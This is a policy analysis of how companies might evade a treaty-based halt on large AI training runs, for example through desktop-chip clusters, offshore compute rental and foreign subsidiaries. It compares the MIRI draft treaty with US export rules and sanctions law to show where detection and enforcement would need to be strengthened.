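# How companies could evade an AI halt their own governments have joined, and what could catch them

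## What would an AI halt forbid companies to do?

An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop training AI systems above a set size or capability, with each state enforcing the stop on everyone under its jurisdiction. No such agreement exists, but one research group has drafted a full text, and two members of the US Congress have introduced a bill that would impose something similar inside the United States. Much of the argument over whether a halt could hold is about whether the US or Chinese government would cheat and what to do about countries that refuse to join. But companies train most of the models that a halt would stop, and a company could break the halt on its own even if its government joined in good faith.

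Nobody has ever run an AI halt, so any judgement about how companies would evade one has to rest on the wording of proposals and on analogies. The closest analogy is the US system of export controls on AI chips, laws that require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries, users or uses. The analogy is loose because a Chinese firm that works around an American export rule is evading a foreign government, whereas a company's own government would enforce a halt, with police and courts at hand. The public record of any such regime also includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

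### Training and the chips it needs

A present-day AI model is a huge collection of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training is any further training of an existing model, for instance to make it better at following instructions or writing code. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which doesn't change its parameters. A halt on training would leave inference legal. The same chips can do either job, so the fact that a data centre is busy doesn't show that it is training a model.

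The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips of any make with that combined speed count as one H100-equivalent. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840 (990 times 16).

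Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they run at 40% of their top speed, one H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), somewhat fewer than it took to train a good model in 2025. A thousand H100s would need about a month. So developers buy chips by the thousand and join them with fast networks, and a company trying to evade a halt would have to do the same to train a large new model in a reasonable time.

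### The limits in the MIRI draft

The worked example of a halt is a proposed treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the treaty text and a commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and monitor AI chips. The treaty focuses on hardware because it is expensive and specialised and comes through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

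The draft sets three limits on computation. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one, first with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed, then with 8-bit arithmetic at 50%, the more favourable assumptions that Scher and colleagues use.

| Limit | Rule above the limit | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, any training run | Report and prior approval | 18 days | 7 days |
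| 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Ban | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP, any training run | Ban | 5 years | 2 years |

A company could train any model using less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. For larger runs that aren't banned, the company's government would have to notify the coalition's technical body in advance and provide all the code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only techniques from an approved list. The draft also restricts AI research, and it has carve-outs for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

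These caps would restrict ordinary business. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The lower cap on post-training is meant for models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the parameters of many such models for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

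A limit on FLOP does little if nobody can see the computation, so the draft also limits hardware. Any set of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they share a site, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job over a network. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident.

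The hardware limit works as intended for new models. A company that kept to 16 unmonitored chips would need two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and would end up with something slightly smaller than a 2025 model. (Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would make the chips faster but wouldn't lower the count, since the draft counts low-precision operations in full.) The limit is weaker against post-training. As the table shows, an unmonitored cluster of legal size could take an existing model past the 10^23 FLOP limit in ten weeks to six months, and a company could easily wait that long. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and say the cluster limit might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double every time in the table, but a company could still complete forbidden post-training within about a year.

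Better algorithms also weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years into a halt, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. For this reason, they would restrict research as well as training.

### Desktop chips, and why the draft adds up capacity

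The cluster limit counts total computing speed, whatever kind of chip supplies it. This matters because AI training may not need data-centre chips. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (Liu, December 2026) reported, citing three people with direct knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms had trained AI on large numbers of linked Nvidia desktop chips. A Korean summary, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), identified the chip as the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia launched in September and is allowed to sell in China because it satisfies US export rules. The successes so far are early tests in pre-training small models. The cards have less memory than data-centre chips and process data more slowly, so a large array of them uses more electricity and costs more to run.

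How far this could go depends on supply, and the reported figures conflict. In October, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million cards and that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. A later Tom's Hardware headline was *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. But 정 reports orders for more than 10 million cards and a plan by Nvidia to make 6 million over the next one to two years. Even the lowest figure, 1% of $70 billion, would buy roughly 60,000 cards at the expected price of $11,000 each.

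None of this is illegal or breaks a halt. When a rule judges chips one model at a time, a manufacturer can design a product that falls just outside it, and customers can build up computing power by buying that product in bulk while every card remains lawful. Under the MIRI draft, the same purchases would be subject to the cluster limit. If each card had a quarter of an H100's speed, the 65th card in a building would make the whole set a covered cluster. The draft's definition of AI chips could also cover hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it.

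The capacity rule can also be evaded, though less easily. It defines what counts as a violation, but someone still has to find the chips. Under the draft, states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips, and the commentary applies this to sales above one H100-equivalent. Someone who bought slower chips a few at a time might never appear in the sales records.

### From a promise between states to a duty on companies

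The treaty would bind companies through their governments. Under Article IV of the draft, each state promises to do no training above the limits itself and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The state then has to put that promise into domestic law and have an agency enforce it. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents: Congress passed an act in 1998 to bind US firms to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the US ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They caution that these precedents show only that states can set up such a mechanism, not that it would work on AI. Their list of twenty definitions doesn't cover "entity" or "jurisdiction", though both terms would matter to a company with offices in a dozen countries.

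This report is about companies that deceive a government which wants to comply with a halt. Evasion by governments themselves is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues pick out two dangers of that kind when they discuss how the agreement could fail. Some governments might never join, and others might join and then run a secret project. Their answers are the traditional ones of arms control: export controls, intelligence gathering, inspections at short notice, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

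Unlike a foreign inspector, that government can order every owner of a large cluster to register, go through chip sellers' records, question the technicians who build data centres and send in the police. If the state itself were cheating, it would control those powers. A company also lacks a state's means of concealment, such as military sites and secrecy laws, though it may not need them for a small project. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By the arithmetic above, a thousand H100s reach the banned training threshold in about a month, so detection is doubtful at some sites large enough for a forbidden run.

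### A domestic version: the Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) is not law, but it is a useful example of how a legislature might address companies directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and by November Casar was talking about a narrower bill for the next Congress.

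*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and review procedures in place. After the pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. Offenders would face prison or, for companies, dissolution. The bill would also commit the United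 States to seeking international agreements to the same end.

Another clause covers systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, quotes from the bill's text. The bill lists six such traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The article objects that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw products already on the market. If that reading is right, the leading developers would be in breach as soon as the bill took effect, and enforcers would first have to decide whom to excuse.

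The MIRI draft regulates computation, while this clause regulates what the finished system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability test, but settled for FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Evasion of a capability rule is much harder to catch. An inspector can in principle establish how much computing a company did, but to show that an undisclosed model has a forbidden trait, the inspector must first find the model and then test it. Even then, the company can claim that it never knew about the trait. But the bill also covers possession and purely internal use, while the FLOP limits in the MIRI draft apply only to training.

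### Why a company might go on in secret

A secret model may be most valuable for internal use. A company could hardly advertise a model it was not allowed to train, which limits the model's commercial value, but it could use the model for AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how automated research might compress years of progress into months, because each generation of systems would help to build the next. By August 2026, according to the briefing, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before. GovAI calls the evidence for such an acceleration preliminary. But an executive who believed in it would expect even a short secret lead to grow, and leads at present are short. Scher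 and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A company that trained undetected for a year while every rival stood still would gain a longer lead than that.

Money already spent on chips creates the same incentive. The $35 billion of desktop cards that Stan describes is one product line for a handful of customers. AI chips typically last only a few years, and Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades, so owners could not store the hardware until the ban ended. Permitted inference would reduce the loss, since the chips could still earn money by running existing models, but how much they earned would depend on whether customers kept paying for models that no longer improved.

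A company that would gladly stop if everyone stopped also has a reason to continue if it suspects that others are cheating. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and the same worry could persist even after one is signed. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, which is why they reject voluntary declarations. Competing companies would have similar doubts about each other but fewer ways to settle them, since a company has no satellites and no right to inspect a rival's data centre. It would have to rely on its government's assurance that the checks were working.

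## Could a company keep training by renting computing power abroad?

A company that wanted to keep training in secret would want chips its government wasn't watching. Its own data centres would be on the register, so the obvious alternative is to rent space in someone else's data centre abroad. Renting requires no construction or hardware purchases, and it leaves little at home beyond some payments, some network traffic and the staff who do the work. Chinese AI firms have rented Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale because US law keeps them from buying the best ones. Most of that rental appears to have been legal until November 2026, when the US government introduced a rule to restrict it. A halt could forbid offshore rental fairly easily on paper, but whether anyone would catch a company doing it depends mostly on the country where the chips are.

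### Why a law about shipping misses rental

The owner of a data centre buys and installs the chips, then sells access to them over a network. The customer's engineers log in from their own offices, upload code and training data, start the run and download the result, a file of parameters that would usually fit on a few hard drives. Only data crosses the border, while the chips stay in place. Some customers rent bare machines and run all the software themselves. Others use a managed platform, where the provider looks after the machines and the customer supplies little more than data and settings.

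The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A chip shipped from Taiwan to Indonesia is an item, but someone in Shanghai who then uses it remotely generally hasn't exported anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, concluded in writing in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

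This left a Chinese company with two lawful options, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). It could rent from a data centre in a third country or from one inside the United States. BIS could have restricted third-country rental by attaching conditions to its licences for exported chips, but it hadn't used that power. It had less power over rental inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there isn't an export.

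A halt could avoid this problem. The United States regulates where chips go partly because it has no direct authority over a company in Shanghai. A state that joined a halt would have authority over its own companies, and could forbid them to train above the limit on anyone's chips in any country. That would close the legal gap, but the state would still have to detect the training.

### What Chinese firms have rented lawfully

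In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Blackwell is the generation after the H100, and the US government does not allow its sale to Chinese firms. The arrangement was legal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* explained that an Indonesian company operated the 32 server racks holding the chips, and that INF Tech wasn't on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign organisations.

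Larger firms did the same. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, Tan writes. In December 2025, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and comply with US rules, according to the technology site TechSpot.

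Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out computing power, and the chips that the leading American AI companies use. The remainder is everything that anyone could rent commercially. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the truth is probably close to the lower figure, and analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million.

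Even 670,000 H100s would add about 60% to China's AI computing power. Running at 40% of top speed, they would together perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, in a little over an hour. As far as King knows, cloud providers don't tell the US government how much computing power they rent to Chinese firms, and they may not keep count. So a lawful market grew this large without an official estimate of its size.

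These deals are also publicly known partly because the companies had little reason to hide them. They could sign contracts in their own names and accept the risk of press coverage. Under a halt, the same contract would be evidence of an offence, so a company would try to hide it. The Chinese cases therefore give a good idea of how easy it is to rent chips abroad, but not of how often a secretive renter would be caught.

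### Kimi K3, and cases that remain allegations

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls to build it. In a post quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had also accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

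The two accusations differ legally. Anyone who supplied GB300 servers to Moonshot needed a US licence, because the rules already covered companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they took delivery. But if a Thai operator owned the other chips and Moonshot only rented time on them, the arrangement was generally legal in July. Kratsios treated both as violations. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with him, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*, and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

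Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, through large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). If the allegation is true, some of K3's quality came from Anthropic's work, which makes it harder to infer from that quality how many chips Moonshot used.

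A few days after the post, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI firms accessed Nvidia hardware overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes two lists the office compiled. One was of countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China, and the other was of countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. The second list was odd for an enforcement office to compile because remote use wasn't illegal.

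The review began because Chinese companies had published strong models, which appeared on public leaderboards. The American government had tolerated rental for years before that without mapping it. A company evading a halt could keep its model for internal use, so enforcers couldn't wait for a published model before looking for rented computing power.

Two other cases, also unproven, involve moving hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has been suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips, and it denies diverting any to China illegally. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say a substantial part ended up in China. No court had convicted any of the three by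 mid-November.

Whatever the outcome of those cases, smuggling appears to be happening on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about the same as King's lower figure for rental. Chinese firms may therefore have obtained as much computing power through legal rental as through smuggling, and renting carried much less risk.

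### The rush before the rule

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies expected the restrictions and were trying to secure Nvidia capacity outside China, citing three people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would push Washington to act. One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, some companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller AI labs were considering doing the same.

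Nvidia was reportedly tightening its own terms at the same time. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. A chip maker that can set such terms could help enforce a halt, since it deals with every large buyer and can refuse to sell them more chips. But a percentage quota limits training only weakly. If the quota applies to capacity, an operator with 2,000 H100s could still rent 980 of them to Chinese customers, and a larger operator could rent out more.

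### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been trying to close the gap since 2024. An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The House debated a new version on 12 January 2026 and passed it by 369 votes to 22. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

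The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. It applies if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds remote access to the things that BIS may regulate, alongside exports, but bans nothing by itself. The new power would cover data centres in the United States as well as those abroad. In July Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. On 12 November it was still pending in the Senate.

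The Senate's text is narrower and covers only infrastructure services, in which the customer rents machines with little else provided. The think tank IAPS points out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the same customer could train the same model on a managed platform and fall outside the definition. IAPS recommends adding platform services to it. A halt could avoid this gap by banning the training itself, whatever kind of service the company used.

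### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November, without waiting for the Senate, the Trump administration's BIS announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order has told US agencies to use for artificial intelligence.)

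The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a licence requirement that applies to the chips, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips must get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Sellers and data centres must check who their customers are. Commercial recommender systems are exempt. The bureau will consider each application on its merits.

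"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, explains that the count covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so operators can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. The firm suggests that operators consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

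The threshold still applies to data centres and the links between them. On its face, the rule doesn't combine the computing power that one customer rents from several unconnected operators. Tan warns that a foreign company could obscure its total by spreading its work over several clusters. The MIRI draft is stricter because it counts chips as one set whenever they work on the same job over a network.

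The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought chips to serve local customers and now wants to rent a large part of them to a Chinese AI firm. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no hardware moves and even if the present owner had nothing to do with the original purchase. Data centres that already provided such services before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That could ruin an operator that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, though one that is content with the chips it has would have less to lose.

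A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Three months earlier, Stanciuc reported that the Commerce Department had shelved draft rules, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

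Courts might not uphold all of this. Stanciuc notes that BIS built its powers around physical goods, and the agency's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 treated cloud services as outside them. A company that challenged the rule could also point out that the House had just voted to give BIS an authority that BIS was claiming to have already. The government would presumably answer that it is still regulating chips, which seems reasonable for new shipments. Tan, writing before the rule, thought BIS could attach conditions to exports. The argument looks weaker for chips that an operator bought years ago without such conditions.

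The rule also takes a position on the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls that position "significant but contestable", so some of the rental that everyone called lawful may end up in dispute.

### The threshold measured against a halt

One H100 counts as 15,840 TPP, so the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses a similar conversion, equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 396 trillion operations a second, so 758 of them perform about 3 × 10^17. At that rate, they would take 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days, to perform 10^24 operations.

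A company could thus stay at the threshold, where the rule requires no licence, and in less than six weeks complete a training run of the size that the MIRI draft bans. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of top speed, the run would take about 15 days. The table compares several amounts of rented capacity, all with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed.

| Rented capacity | Time to 10^23 FLOP (ban on post-training) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban on any training) |
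|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's cluster limit | 6 months | 5 years |
| 80 H100s | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 758 H100s, the US rule's threshold | 4 days | 39 days |
| 2,300 chips, as in the INF Tech case | 30 hours | 13 days |
| 15,000 chips, as in the Tencent deal | 5 hours | 2 days |

The last two rows count each Blackwell chip as one H100. Blackwell chips are considerably faster than H100s, so the real times would be shorter.

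The number BIS chose may still suit its own purpose. The United States wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running the most advanced models at scale, and those models now take far more than 10^24 operations. Tan remarks that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model, which is a kind of post-training, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. INF Tech is a small customer for export control purposes, but its rented hardware would be enough to break the MIRI draft's ban on post-training in little more than a day.

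A halt would need a much lower threshold. To keep a customer from reaching 10^24 operations within a year, at the same 40% utilization, the limit would have to be about 80 H100s, a tenth of the American figure. Enforcing the ban on post-training, which has a lower threshold, over the same period would require a limit of 8. That is one standard server, and many universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses rent that much. Cloud providers would have to examine all of these customers, or governments would have to accept that some forbidden post-training would go undetected.

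Counting usage as well as capacity might work better. The American rule is based on how fast the available chips are, while a halt limits the total number of operations, and a customer can reach any total on slow hardware by waiting. At 40% of top speed, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 H100-hours, and reaching the post-training limit takes about 70,000. Providers that charge by the hour already have this number for each customer. A company using 80 chips for a year would show about the same total as one using 758 chips for 39 days, and both would attract attention. A limit set in chip-hours would still need some allowance for efficiency, since a run using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of top speed would need only about 280,000 hours for the same 10^24 operations. Someone would also have to add up the bills from different providers, which the providers have no reason to do among themselves.

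### Where the export-control analogy fails

The Chinese firms had their own government's support. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that on 17 November China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access. Beijing had no interest in helping Washington find out what Chinese firms were renting. In a halt that China had joined, the same ministry would be trying to stop such rentals. It could ask Tencent for its foreign contracts, look at the payments and question the engineers. The United States can do none of this to a Chinese company in China, so it has had to work through chip sellers and data centre owners.

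A halt would also change the host countries' interests. Tan lists several objections to cloud controls, including that Southeast Asian governments would lose revenue and resent American authority over data centers in their countries. Operators tired of American paperwork might also switch to Chinese chips. The threat to switch has some force while the United States and China compete for customers. If both had joined a halt, an operator that lost access to Nvidia couldn't turn to Huawei, because China would be applying the same conditions. Together, the two countries would control the supply of advanced chips far more completely than the United States does now.

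Other differences make a halt harder to enforce. American officials can tolerate some leakage in an export control, because slowing China down achieves part of its purpose. A halt set at a fixed number of operations fails each time a company completes a run above that number, and such a run needs little computing power compared with the size of the rental market. If inspectors could account for 99% of King's lower figure, the missing 1% would be 6,700 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 operations in under five days.

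The American rule also depends on American control of the technology. It covers chips in Thailand because US export law still applies to advanced chips after they leave the country. Most states that joined a halt would have no such control over hardware abroad. A French or Indian government could punish its own company for renting chips in Thailand, but it would need help from the US or Thai government to do anything about the chips themselves.

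### Hosts that have joined and hosts that haven't

If the company rents in another participating state, its home government has authority over the company and the host government has authority over the data centre. Under the MIRI draft, the host would already be monitoring any covered chip cluster. Host officials could order the provider to hand over its contracts and usage records. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly for privacy reasons, but they have the technical means to do so.

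Renting would then gain the company little. It would still have to disguise the training, as it would in its own data centre, and it would also have to deceive a provider that could lose its business for ignoring a violation. The weak point would be communication between the two governments. The host government might see that a foreign customer had used 700,000 chip-hours but not know whether that was suspicious. The home government might know that the company had declared no large project but never hear about the chip-hours. The governments would need a routine way to share and compare this information, especially if the company had rented in three or four countries at once.

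A host country that stayed out of the halt has no duty to check for banned training, and may have a financial reason not to. Tan cites a projection that the Southeast Asian data centre market alone will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and a country that rented out computing power without asking questions could expect more business once other countries began asking them. Tan also suspects that Chinese firms already prefer third countries to the United States because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, companies choose a host partly by how much its government can see, even when the rental is legal, and a halt would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

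The home government would have to rely on what it could find on its own territory, such as payments to a foreign data centre, large transfers of data, or an employee willing to talk. Intelligence services might locate the building, but a satellite picture doesn't show who is renting the chips inside. The participating states could also stop supplying the host with new chips, using the American rule as a rough model. This would take time to work because AI chips last for several years, and a data centre that already had 2,000 H100s could complete a banned run in about two weeks.

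A cut-off would therefore help most if it came before the halt, while the countries likely to stay out still had few chips. But governments would probably negotiate a halt in public for months, which would give companies warning. Chinese firms began reserving foreign computing capacity when they only suspected that Washington was about to act, and contracts in that market run for five to seven years. A company that expected a halt could sign such a contract while it was still legal, in a country it expected to stay out.

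## Does a halt follow a company into its foreign subsidiaries?

A company that rents chips abroad depends on a provider that could report it or cut it off. With more time and money, it could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the halt and have the subsidiary buy the chips, hire the engineers and do the training. The parent would get the model without having trained it.

In law, a subsidiary is a separate person from the company that owns it. It signs its own contracts, owes its own debts, and normally falls under the law of the country where its owner set it up. A foreign branch is legally part of the parent company. If an American company trained a forbidden model at a foreign branch, the American company would be the offender, but if its subsidiary trained the model in the same building, the offender would be a foreign company.

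The MIRI draft requires each state to stop training by entities "within its jurisdiction" but doesn't define the phrase. A narrow reading would exclude a subsidiary that was set up abroad and operates there, while a broad one would cover any company the state can control through a domestic parent. Each legislature would have to choose, and companies would have a reason to put their headquarters in a state that chose the narrow reading. The choice matters mainly when the subsidiary is in a country that hasn't joined the halt, because a host country that has joined would have its own duty to stop the subsidiary.

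The home state still has some control over a foreign subsidiary. It can punish the parent company, forbid its own citizens to take part, or attach conditions to exports of chips and software. The American sanctions on Iran are a well-documented precedent for punishing the parent.

### How Congress reached the subsidiaries in Iran

Before 2012, the main US sanctions on Iran applied to "US persons", which included American companies, their foreign branches, and American citizens wherever they lived. The term didn't cover an American company's foreign subsidiaries, so they could trade with Iran as long as no American took part in the business or approved it. Halliburton, the Texas oil-services company, worked in Iran through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands with an office in Dubai.

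Congress closed the gap in August 2012 with section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. The US Code's *Liability of parent companies for violations of sanctions by foreign subsidiaries* (2020) gives the text. It told the president to prohibit foreign entities that Americans own or control from knowingly doing business with Iran's government, or with anyone under its jurisdiction, wherever the same deal would be illegal for an American. An American parent owns or controls a foreign entity if it meets any one of three tests:

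- it holds more than 50% of the equity, by vote or by value;
- it holds a majority of the seats on the board;
- it otherwise controls the entity's "actions, policies, or personnel decisions".

If the subsidiary breaks the prohibition, the American parent is liable. A commentary on Mondaq (2012) noted that no earlier law had made a US company liable in this way, and that the liability seemed to be strict, meaning that it applied even if the parent knew nothing about the deal. Strict liability may be the law's most useful feature for a halt, because a parent could order secret training in a conversation and leave no record. Under a rule like section 218, a prosecutor would need to prove that the subsidiary had trained the model and that the parent controlled the subsidiary, but not that anyone had given the order.

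Section 218 applies only the civil penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, to the parent. In 2012 the maximum was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. An executive can't be imprisoned under Section 218 alone for what a subsidiary did. Akin Gump's *New Iran Sanctions Legislation Extends to Foreign Affiliates of U.S. Companies* explained that the Act containing Section 218 also required companies with securities listed in the United States to disclose certain Iranian business, including that of their affiliates. Investors and journalists could check those disclosures.

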